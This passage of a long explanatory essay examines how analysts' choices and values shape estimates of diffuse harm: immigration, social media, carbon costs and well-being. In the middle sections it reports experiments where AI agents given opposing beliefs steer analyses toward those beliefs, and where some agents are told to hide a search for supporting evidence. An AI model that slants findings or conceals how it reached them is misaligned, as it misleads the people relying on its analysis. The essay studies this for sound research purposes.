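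The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two extremes was therefore 0.033. It grew to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. They traced about two-thirds of this larger gap to combinations of five design choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into a single score;
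- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals per year);
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The 2022 analysis found no effect of researchers' attitudes, but it held their design choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that if politics influences results through those choices, holding them constant removes the effect the analysis was meant to detect. Controlling for education in the payroll data raises the same problem.

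Other participants had rated each team's design without seeing its results. On a standardised scale, the average rating was 0.35 for moderate teams, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Reviewers could therefore tell from the design alone that some choices were unusual. Borjas and Breznau caution that an unconventional design may still be closer to the truth.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the original numbers, but the association disappeared when they re-analysed the data. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with the same disciplinary background. Under Borjas and Breznau's coding, four teams each had a category to themselves, so they had no comparison teams and contributed nothing to the estimate of ideology's effect. Their 80 estimates ran against the ideology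 hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl call this coding an error, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they corrected it. The effect also became indistinguishable from zero when they constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper did.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports results from 84 models, of which 81 showed no significant association. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it. The post adds that the simple association was near zero and became significant only after adjustment for discipline, and that the original paper did not give the justification this pattern needs.

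Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was false and that nothing in the critique called for a correction. They noted that their paper had acknowledged its small sample and its reliance on data collected for another purpose. In another version of the reply, posted under the same title, Breznau and Borjas (2026) wrote that Auspurg and Brüderl had published rechecks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and that this suggested the critics might be biased too. That record could also mean that Auspurg and Brüderl pick studies that already look doubtful. Neither explanation bears on whether the four teams belong in the comparison.

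The two sides cannot agree on whether the coding was an error or a choice, and counting models does not settle it. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 variants of their own analysis and found a significant effect in 88.2 per cent of them, at a lenient threshold of 0.10. Both sets of models draw on the same estimates, and each side decided which models were reasonable to include. Nine anti-immigration teams are too few to show whether politics influenced the results. The teams' disagreement about immigration itself does not depend on whether it did.

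Borjas and Breznau said in the original paper that the effect depended on adjusting for discipline, but a reader had to work through the coding to find out that the adjustment took four teams out of the comparison.

### Opposite conclusions for $1.68 each

Researchers can't randomly assign political beliefs to human analysts, but they can use a prompt to assign them to AI agents, which are programs that write and run their own code. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data on immigration and welfare. In a short paragraph, they told each agent that it was a scientist who wanted immigration laws to be either much tougher or much more relaxed. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and didn't tell any agent to reach a particular result.

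In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten specifications, looked at all its results so far and decided what to try next. After 100 specifications, it chose one as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each of the two beliefs, then did the same for three other disputed questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. The agents produced 160 reports in total.

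Agents with the pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with the anti-immigration belief tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap was 0.020. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed in the expected direction, with a gap of 0.008. Opposed beliefs also led to different findings on the other three questions, and the gaps were similar with a different AI model.

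The logs show that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between them widened as they chose what to try next, and again when they picked a final specification. At one point, two agents had almost identical negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the comparison, and planned to add controls for them. Both responses are reasonable, and a reader of either report would have no reason to object.

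### What the reviewers passed

An independent AI reviewer, running on a different company's model, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent). Miao and colleagues also gave each of 40 sampled reports to three people with doctoral-level training in statistics, and a majority passed 31 of the reports (78 per cent). The gaps between opposed agents are based only on reports that the AI reviewer had passed.

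Passing meant less than readers might infer from these figures. Reviewers were asked whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question, and were told to overlook limitations that any analysis of the same data would share. Another AI system had already checked each analysis and repaired faulty statistical inference where it could. The human reviewers also disagreed a good deal. They passed 69 per cent of the reports on average, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

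In about a fifth of the sample, a majority of the human reviewers found a serious fault. But the reviews did not help decide between the two sides, because the AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposite beliefs. Re-running the analyses would not have helped either. Each agent supplied a script that reproduces its chosen figure, so a checker who ran the scripts would confirm two contradictory findings.

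Miao and colleagues calculate that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the human ideological gap. That benchmark is shaky because it comes from the data that Borjas and Breznau are disputing with Auspurg and Brüderl. It also sorts the human teams by whether they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare. Borjas and Breznau sorted them by whether they wanted tougher immigration laws, and someone can hold either view without the other.

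The result for the agents does not depend on this comparison, because the experimenters assigned the beliefs and held everything else constant. But a milder prompt might have produced a smaller effect. The prompt they used told agents with a belief to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered, and reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round.

### How unusual is the reported result?

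Miao and colleagues propose a number that tells readers how a published result compares with the results that other defensible analyses would have given. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. The calculation starts with a reference set of analyses of the same data that have passed review. It then finds what share of them gave a result at or below the published one, and what share gave a result at or above it:

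*m-value = 2 × the smaller of the two shares*

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines other data. The m-value holds the data fixed and looks at other analyses.

Suppose 100 analyses of the companion app pass review, and two of them give a net effect of −6,000 or lower. The share at or below −6,000 is 0.02, which is smaller than the share at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share, so the published figure of −6,000 has an m-value of 0.04 and is among the most negative results the data would support. If 30 of the 100 had given −6,000 or lower, the m-value would be 0.60 and the result would be ordinary.

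For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 60 agents, 20 for each of the two beliefs and 20 with no stated belief. The agents fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 survived quality control and review. At $1.68 a run, the whole set cost about $100, and it can be reused for every published claim about the same question and data. About 71 per cent of the estimates were negative. The middle 95 per cent ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a span 2.8 times as wide as the margin of error a typical single analysis would report.

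The set also shows how particular choices shift the result. Measuring immigration as a stock made a positive conclusion much less likely, and measuring it as a flow made one much more likely. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. A statistical model given only an analysis's choices, sample size and number of countries could predict with high accuracy whether its estimate was positive. A reader who knows these patterns learns more from a report, because they can tell from its methods section which result its choices favor.

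Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 estimates by the human teams. If these estimates were random draws from the reference set, 5 per cent would have m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5 per cent. Among statistically significant estimates, the share was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and AI agents use different methods, since about a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never tried.

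A low m-value therefore shows that a result is unusual, not that it is biased or wrong. If 95 of 100 analyses rely on the same poor comparison group, the five that avoid it will probably have low m-values and be the only ones worth believing.

### Who chooses the reference set

The m-value also depends on who assembles the alternatives. Suppose that all 100 analyses of the app compared users with people who had never installed it. A critic adds 100 more that compare current users with former ones, and 60 of these give −6,000 or lower. With the 2 from the original set, 62 of the 200 analyses now give −6,000 or lower, so the smaller share is 0.31 and the m-value of the same report rises from 0.04 to 0.62.

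Miao and colleagues state that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared reference set. In their study, they chose the question, the data and seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary. They used one AI model to write the beliefs and another to classify which analyses were defensible. When they rebuilt the set with agents from a different company, the human estimates ranked in almost the same order. This is good evidence that the choice of AI model mattered little, though both models may have learned the same habits from the same published research.

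At $100, an interested party could also build several sets and publish the one in which its finding looks typical. The m-value would protect readers better if someone with no stake in the answer fixed the set before anyone calculated the result. Even then, a set built from the app team's survey could not include the users' friends, because the survey did not cover them.

### An auditor who sees everything

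In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave an AI auditor the complete transcript of every run, including code, intermediate results and the final report. They also fixed the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, so that the AI analysts could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions.

Four AI models analysed three datasets, which covered football referees, programmers working with AI assistance, and Americans' television viewing and political views. Some agents were given neutral instructions, and others were told to expect the hypothesis to be true or false. Two more groups were told to search for supporting evidence, and one of these was also told not to mention the search in the report.

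Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 per cent) passed the audit. The auditor rejected runs for invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or missing uncertainty. It rejected 53 and 57 per cent of runs in the two groups that searched for support, compared with 21 to 23 per cent in the others. The transcripts therefore helped to expose a deliberate search.

The audit narrowed the spread of results, but on the television question, the estimates that passed the audit still ranged from negative to positive. Across the three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical agents and those given the strongest instructions to find support. The audit reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

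Unlike Miao and colleagues, Bertran and colleagues found that merely telling an agent to expect a particular answer had only a modest effect. The results may differ because of how much searching the agents did. Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit 100 specifications, with a reminder of their beliefs before each batch of ten, and then choose one. This gave even a mild preference more chances to affect the result.

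### Social media and adolescents

The long debate over whether social media harms teenagers shows how choices of outcome, exposure and controls work in a real case of suspected diffuse harm. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to avoid depending on an analyst's choices by using specification-curve analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. According to *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, they used surveys of about 350,000 people and found a small negative association between digital technology use and adolescents' well-being.

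A specification curve covers only the choices its designers put into it. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* objects that several studies reporting small associations had included television, which has a weaker link with well-being than digital media does. Some had also controlled for factors such as physical activity and attitudes to school, through which technology may cause harm.

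Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made a more detailed case against another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used diaries of how young people spent their day and found no meaningful link with well-being. They listed six choices that, in their view, had made the association look smaller:

| Choice | Orben and Przybylski | Objection by Twenge and colleagues |
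|---|---|---|
| Shape of the link | A straight line | Light users do best, and problems are concentrated among heavy users |
| Amount of use | Mostly whether someone did an activity at all | Time spent is what matters |
| Type of use | All screen activities together | Social media is more harmful than television or phone calls |
| Population | Girls and boys together | The link is stronger for girls |
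| Controls | Parents' distress, closeness to parents, attitudes to school | Screen use may affect these |
| Outcome | Left out some measures, such as self-esteem in Irish data | Heavy gamers were 73 per cent more likely to have low self-esteem |

The choice of exposure alone can change the result a good deal. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports that in earlier American surveys the correlation with happiness ranged from −0.01 for reading news online to −0.11 for using the internet.

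Analysts also choose how to express a result, and they could truthfully report the same data as a negligible correlation or a near doubling of risk. In the Irish data, 12.0 per cent of heavy screen users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4 per cent of light users. Suppose that one adolescent in ten is a heavy user and the rest are light users. The correlation between heavy use and having problems is then only about 0.07, and heavy use accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation. But if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 5,600 extra cases in every million adolescents.

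Some of these objections are stronger than others. One of the measures of attitudes to school included a question about how often the child felt unhappy there, and controlling for unhappiness when unhappiness is the outcome is close to an error. Whether to control for parents' distress is harder to judge. If a child's screen use upsets the parents, controlling for their distress hides part of the harm. But if distressed parents leave their children in front of screens and also make them unhappy, failing to control for it exaggerates the harm. Twenge and colleagues' preferred choices also let an analyst pick the sex, the activity and the cut-off for heavy use, which gives many chances to find a large difference.

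Analysts still have this freedom with newer data. For their 2026 experiment, Miao and colleagues used surveys of about 51,000 American high-school students from 2019, 2021 and 2023. Agents with the belief that social media harms teenagers reported larger effects than sceptical agents did, even among analyses that passed review. This gap measures how far the analyst can move the result, but not the size of any harm. All these studies also compare heavier users with lighter ones, so any harm that both groups share would cancel out.

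### Making the choices visible

Preregistration is the best-known remedy. Researchers publish their plan before they see the data, which prevents them from choosing an analysis for its result. This works well for an experiment that hasn't started. But analyses of diffuse harm often use surveys that anyone can already download, and an agent can try 100 specifications on them in 15 minutes. A dishonest analyst could therefore search first and register afterwards. Even an honest plan can favor one result, because someone who knows that stock measures of immigration tend to produce negative results can register a stock measure in good faith.

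A log of everything the analyst tried would show these choices more directly. Borjas and Breznau had no record of the specifications that the human teams discarded, and they suggest that documenting researchers' workflows may be the most promising direction for this kind of research. AI agents can keep such a record automatically, but the log of one run does not show how many other runs the user discarded. A log would be much more convincing if an outside body hosted the data and recorded every run. Bertran and colleagues add that analysts should publish their exact prompts, which would expose an instruction to search for supporting results without disclosing the search.

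Somebody also has to interpret the logs. Bertran and colleagues extracted 1,120 decisions from one group of 207 runs on the referee data, and about a third did not fit their prepared list of decision types. Balaji and colleagues built their categories from the code and found 17 decisions that many analyses faced and analysts resolved differently. The method of calculating standard errors (the margin of uncertainty around an estimate) had the strongest connection with the final verdict, and few lay readers would have checked it first.

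Fixing the estimand addresses Engzell's complaint that teams under one heading were testing different hypotheses. It still leaves plenty of room for disagreement, as the television question showed. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between opposed agents even after prescribing the exact quantity to estimate. Fixing more of the analysis can narrow the range of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the full documented method of one human team from the referee study, most of the agents' estimates fell close to the team's.

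Whoever writes such a specification makes the choices for every analyst. If a regulator defines the harm of companion apps as the average effect on users, every analyst who follows the definition will leave out users' friends, and their agreement will make the omission harder to notice. Preregistration and logs cannot supply what is missing, because they record only what analysts planned or did. The regulator could publish the draft question before anyone collects data and invite people to name groups or effects that it leaves out.

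## Can someone with different values check a total that weighs harms against benefits?

Two readers can agree on the question and on every effect the companion app had, and still disagree about whether it did net harm, because they add the effects up differently. The team counted every well-being point equally, but someone who gives isolated people priority would not. Any verdict on net harm is a sum of this form:

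*total = sum of (weight × conversion rate × discount factor × size of effect)*

Researchers can try to measure the size of each effect. The other three terms depend at least partly on values.

The weight is how much one person's gain or loss counts. Leaving out the users' friends gives them a weight of zero, and a reader who cares most about the worse-off will give the losses of the worse-off a weight above 1. The conversion rate puts different kinds of harm on one scale. US agencies convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The discount factor makes later effects count less. At a discount rate of *r* a year, an effect *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as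 the same effect today.

### Break-even weights

A reader who rejects the team's weights does not have to redo the study. If *w* is the weight on the isolated users' gains, the net effect is 30,000*w* − 36,000, which is zero at a break-even weight of 36,000/30,000, or 1.2. The reader only has to decide whether their own weight is above or below 1.2. Someone who thinks these gains matter between one and a half and three times as much as other people's can conclude that the app did net good without choosing an exact weight.

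This check takes a minute, but it is only as good as the two subtotals. The break-even weight moves when they do:

| Components | Gains | Losses | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's report | 30,000 | 36,000 | 1.20 |
| Other users lose 0.003 each | 30,000 | 27,000 | 0.90 |
| Four million friends added | 30,000 | 44,000 | 1.47 |
| Both changes | 30,000 | 35,000 | 1.17 |

A reader who gives the isolated users double weight finds a net benefit in every row, so the dispute over the comparison group doesn't affect their verdict. A reader who counts everyone equally finds net harm in three rows and a net benefit in the fourth, so they need to know who is right about the comparison group.

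Readers can also reweight only the figures that the report gives separately. An average loss of 0.004 points could mean that all nine million users lost an amount too small to feel, or that 36,000 of them lost a full point each. The subtotal is 36,000 points in both cases. A reader who thinks that losses too small to feel count for nothing, or that large losses deserve extra weight, can't adjust the subtotal without knowing which case occurred.

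### The social cost of carbon

The best-documented total of this kind is the social cost of carbon, an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The harm is very diffuse because each tonne slightly affects everyone on Earth for centuries. Analysts project population, economic growth and emissions, estimate how much warming the extra tonne adds, convert that warming into damage, and discount it to a present value. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to value rules that cut emissions.

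*How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025) illustrates the importance of discounting with an example in which spending $10 trillion today would prevent $100 trillion of damage a century from now. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the damage has a present value of about $14 trillion, so prevention is worth the money. At 3 per cent, the present value is about $5 trillion, so it is not. The break-even rate is about 2.3 per cent.

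The official US figure has changed with almost every administration. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the main estimates were:

| Administration | Estimate | Discount rate | Whose damage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $50 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Trump, first term | $7 | 3% | US only |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Everyone's |
| Trump, second term | None | – | US only, unless the law requires more |

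The first two figures are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports the fall from $50 to $7 in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). Both estimates used the same economic models and, in this comparison, the same discount rate, so the sevenfold difference is due to scope. The first Trump administration also published estimates at a 7 per cent discount rate, which were as low as $1 in a 2019 rule on power plants.

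The jump to $190, which first appeared in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), has more than one cause. Kemp and Van Doren attribute it mainly to the lower discount rate, but figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) suggest that the new models mattered too. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the cost of a tonne emitted in 2030 rose from $89 in the 2021 estimates to $140 in the 2023 estimates. That increase reflects newer research and a different way of applying the rate.

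### Where a discount rate comes from

Some economists take the discount rate from financial markets. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' analyses, chose 3 per cent in 2003 because US government bonds had earned about that much above inflation over the previous 30 years. Returns later fell to about 2 per cent, which was the argument for lowering the rate. A critic can easily check the bond figures. But the economist William Nordhaus starts from the same bond returns and prefers 4.5 per cent, because he treats risk and uncertainty differently.

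A serious argument for the market approach is that $10 trillion invested at 3 per cent would grow to more than $190 trillion in a century, so future people would be better off with the investment than with $100 trillion less damage. Kemp and Van Doren answer that no market can securely pass money to people living centuries from now. Interest rates also reflect how people weigh one part of their own lives against another, not how they would weigh their own interests against those of their descendants.

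Other economists build the rate from explicit ethical judgements, using a formula based on the work of Frank Ramsey:

*r = δ + η × g*

Here *g* is economic growth, *δ* is how much less people's well-being counts per year just because they live later, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 used 0.1 per cent for *δ*, 1 for *η* and 1.3 per cent for *g*, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used a rate of 5.5 per cent and recommended much milder policies. He attributed the disagreement to the discount rate rather than to climate science.

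Very high and very low values of *δ* both have uncomfortable implications. At 1.5 per cent, the well-being of people alive in 50 years counts about half as much as ours, and that of people alive in 300 years counts about 1 per cent as much. Ramsey thought any value above zero indefensible. But a value of zero can, under some assumptions, require each generation to give up nearly everything for later ones.

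### Weights for poorer people

If a dollar is worth less to richer people in the future, it should also be worth less to richer people today. OMB accepted this reasoning in 2023 when it revised Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis, and allowed agencies to weight effects by income:

*weight = (group's income / US median income)^−η*

OMB suggested 1.4 for *η*, so a dollar of damage to someone with half the US median income counts as about $2.64. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to GIVE, one of the three models behind the $190 estimate, and found that the weighting raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Most climate damage falls outside the United States, and the median American is richer than about 90 per cent of the world's people. With a *δ* of 0.1 per cent, the weighted figure was more than $1,300 a tonne.

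Raising *η* can lower or raise the total, because it discounts damage to richer future generations but gives more weight to poor countries today. A reader who accepts both the discounting and the weighting therefore needs a reason to use a high *η* for one and a low *η* for the other. Prest and colleagues also point out that costs and benefits must use the same reference income, and readers can check this whatever their values.

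Germany uses income weights in its official estimate, but as of August 2024 no US agency had used them. OMB's revised guide made the weights optional, and they lapsed when OMB withdrew it in February 2025 (date from *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Viscusi had advised OMB to drop the weights because economists did not agree on them (*Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, 2025). Most of the nine reviewers opposed the main changes on discounting, distribution and scope, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

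Viscusi also shows that ordinary totals already contain weights. Agencies use one average value of a statistical life for all Americans, although poorer people have less to spend on safety. For a worker at the 10th percentile of income, that average is 1.9 times the value based on people with similar incomes. For deaths abroad, the EPA adjusted the value to local income. An "unweighted" total therefore valued a poor American's death above the income-based figure, but valued a poor foreigner's death below an American's. Viscusi adds that outsiders could apply a different value to the foreign deaths only if the EPA reported those deaths separately from American ones.

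### What re-running the model could settle

The EPA published the code and replication files for its 2023 estimates, and critics soon used the GIVE model. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes using these estimates in policy. Their runs reproduced the EPA's GIVE results. They then changed one assumption at a time, with these results for a tonne emitted in 2030:

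| Change | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None (discount rate of 2%) | $219 |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | $350 |
| Discount rate of 2.5% | $145 |
| No damage counted after 150 years | $127 |
| Lower climate sensitivity | $80 |

People with very different values could agree on what total the model produces from given assumptions. Checking that the total follows from those assumptions was much easier than building the model.

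The changes look alike in the code, but disagreements about them would have to be settled in different ways. Climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles, is a physical quantity. Better measurements should eventually narrow the estimates, though re-running GIVE will not. No measurement can show how much our great-grandchildren's welfare should count. The 150-year limit involves both a factual question and a question of values. Frei and colleagues defend it because nobody can forecast the economy that far ahead. They are right about that, but stopping the sum gives everyone alive after that date a weight of zero, and being unsure how large a harm will be is not a reason to expect no harm.

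Re-running a model can also reveal choices that a short description leaves out, such as how a "2 per cent" discount rate is applied. Standard GIVE applies its 2 per cent rate through Ramsey's formula, so the rate is higher in simulated futures with fast growth, and its estimate for 2020 is $185. When Frei and colleagues used a constant 2 per cent instead, a few extreme simulations dominated the average, and the estimate rose to $697.

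Frei and colleagues conclude that GIVE is too easy to manipulate to guide policy. Their results show that a single headline figure is a poor guide for anyone who does not share the assumptions behind it. But a total should change when the values change, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would have to leave out some of their values.

### Leaving the damage out

The second Trump administration stopped using an official estimate of the dollar value of harm from greenhouse gas emissions. In January 2025 an executive order disbanded the group that maintained it. In May, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies not to put a dollar value on these emissions except in the few cases, if any, where the law requires it. Clark's reasons are that the uncertainties are too great and the figures would mislead the public. The memo lists the choice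 of discount rate as an uncertainty alongside future population and the effects of emissions, although research alone can't settle that choice.

Clark has a point that a doubtful number can look more solid than it is. But an agency that compares costs and benefits in dollars and leaves out climate damage gives that damage a weight of zero in the total. This matters for decisions the administration has since made. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* covers a power plant repeal from the autumn. Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026) reports that in late October the administration announced it would rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. The EPA had published its $190 estimate to support those limits.

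The vehicle repeal shows how a dispute about values can hide one about facts. Officials said it would save Americans $1.3 trillion. FactCheck.org explained in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure counts the savings on vehicles and chargers but not the extra spending on fuel and maintenance. One of the EPA's own scenarios included that spending and used the government's central forecast of fuel prices. In that scenario, the repeal cost Americans a net $180 billion with climate damage and air pollution valued at zero, so even a reader who did not care about the climate would find a loss.

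Most of the EPA's other scenarios showed a net saving. Some assumed cheaper oil, and half counted only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings. The EPA justifies leaving out later savings by arguing that drivers may dislike something about efficient cars, in which case lower fuel bills only make up for it. But if drivers are bad at predicting fuel costs, the later savings are a real benefit. Economists can investigate which is true, and people who disagree about climate change have no reason to disagree about the answer.

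Rebuilding the analysis gave yet another answer. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series from the research institute Resources for the Future, which helped to develop GIVE, used the institute's own model of the vehicle market and included climate damage. In August 2026, it estimated that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost at least $700 billion by 2050. In November, Resources for the Future estimated that extra air pollution, including from power plants, would add about $780 billion in harm. Someone who counts only damage to Americans could not use the first figure without a breakdown of its climate part by country.

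### Can analysts leave the values to others?

Viscusi recommended reporting results at several discount rates, partly so that a later administration with other views could use them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether analysis can, in general, be separated from value judgments in this way.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which people with different values may judge differently. We would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject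 hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who use the finding can decide what to do.

Jeffrey's proposal works well for part of the app report. Suppose the team reports a 90 per cent probability that other users lost more than 0.0033 points each, the loss above which the app does net harm. A regulator who requires a probability of 80 per cent before acting would restrict the app and one who requires 95 per cent would not, but both can use the same report. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the claim that 90 per cent is the right number.

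Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* extends Jeffrey's approach, arguing that scientists can avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully. It gives the UN's climate panel as an example. One way to do this is to state findings conditionally. People with any values can accept the claim "If the comparison group is sound and every point counts equally, the app did net harm of 6,000 points." Carrier's *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (2021) similarly recommends that advisers treat values as separate premises and offer several policy packages for different social goals.

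Critics say that values influence an analysis before it has any results to report. Heather Douglas gave the example of scientists examining slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. Experts disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting an unclear slide as a tumour risks a false alarm, and counting it as healthy risks missing a real danger, so the tumour count can depend on which mistake the scientists consider worse.

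The app team would face similar choices. Some people stop answering the survey, and the team must decide whether to assume that they are doing badly. It must also decide whether someone who opened the app twice counts as a user. The team could state a separate result for every combination of options, but 20 choices with two options each would produce more than a million results. If it publishes one result with 20 conditions attached, that result may be true but give a regulator little help. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the climate panel does not escape this problem.

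The critics' argument does not show that values decided any particular choice. A team can pick the option it thinks most accurate without asking which error would be worse. *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* (Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht, 2023) rejects Douglas's conclusion that the ideal of value-free science is unfounded, though the philosopher Matthew Brown notes that most, but not all, specialists now side against the ideal. A team that did ask which error would be worse could make the same choices and write the same report, so someone checking the app report may not be able to tell whether values played a part. Conditional results are therefore very useful for a few large choices, such as the weight on isolated users, but they cannot cover every judgement that went into the estimate of 0.004.

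### What counts as well-being

Values also enter through definitions. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation mixed if it is about something whose definition relies on a standard of what is good, as in "The app lowers well-being". Inductive risk concerns how much evidence a claim needs, whereas a mixed claim contains a value judgement even if the evidence is perfect.

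Suppose the team measured well-being by asking people how satisfied they felt. An isolated user who talks to the app every evening may feel better and see even fewer people than before. That user has gained if satisfaction is all that matters, but may have lost if human company is part of a good life. On a scale that included company, the isolated users' average gain might be 0.01 points instead of 0.03. Even if the other users' losses stayed at 36,000, the break-even weight would rise from 1.2 to 3.6. A reader who prefers that scale cannot calculate the new weight from the published subtotals, because the team never asked about company.

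Different measures of welfare conflict in practice. Viscusi observes that self-reported happiness is lowest in middle age, which is when people are willing to pay the most to reduce their risk of dying. An analyst who switched from one measure to the other would reach a different conclusion about whose lives most need protecting.

Researchers usually validate a well-being questionnaire by comparing its scores with other questionnaires or with behaviour. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova warns that this turns a philosophical problem into a technical one and hides the value judgements. Betz could answer that the team should say "if well-being is satisfaction, the app lowers it". That makes the claim honest, but it doesn't tell readers who define well-being differently whether the app lowers well-being in their sense. Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, but to make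 the value judgements openly and involve the people they affect.

### Finding someone to ask

A regulator who is unsure how much weight isolated users deserve might want to consult an expert on ethics. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains why this is harder than consulting a mechanic, whose work anyone can check by seeing whether the car starts. Morality is plausibly what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which it takes expertise to recognise expertise. Outsiders have no test for who is an expert in such a subject, and it has no link to another subject with such a test.

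The regulator could test a statistician by checking earlier forecasts against what happened, but can't test an ethicist this way, because no event will show whether the right weight was 1 or 2. If the regulator has poor judgement and picks the ethicist whose advice sounds most sensible, they will tend to pick a poor adviser, who will then confirm their mistake. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. An AI system that advised on weights would be just as hard to test.

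Nguyen argues that people have some means of finding experts on such subjects, though they remain vulnerable to the trap. Some philosophers have instead concluded that expert advice is useless here. Break-even weights reduce the danger in some cases, because the regulator only needs to know whether the weight is above 1.2, and advisers who disagree about the exact number may agree on that. They help less when reasonable opinions fall on both sides of the break-even value, as with a discount rate of 2.3 per cent.

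Alexandrova's approach doesn't require identifying moral experts. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* bases the legitimacy of the science on making value judgements openly, including the relevant people and paying attention to conflicts between their values, rather than on getting well-being right. An outsider can check much of that by looking at who took part and whether the researchers published their reasons. But a fair process can still produce a bad weight, and some of the people affected may be missing from it. Isolated users are probably among the least likely to attend a public consultation, and most of the people a tonne of carbon dioxide will harm have not been born.

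## What have people's checks of such analyses cost, and what did they catch?

A regulator who has settled on weights still has to decide whether the estimated effects are right. The best-documented check of a study of diffuse harm concerns air pollution in the United States. Dockery and colleagues (1993), in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. After adjusting for smoking and other personal traits, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They mainly suspected fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel. No death certificate gives fine particles as the cause of death, so the harm shows up only as a difference in death rates between cities.

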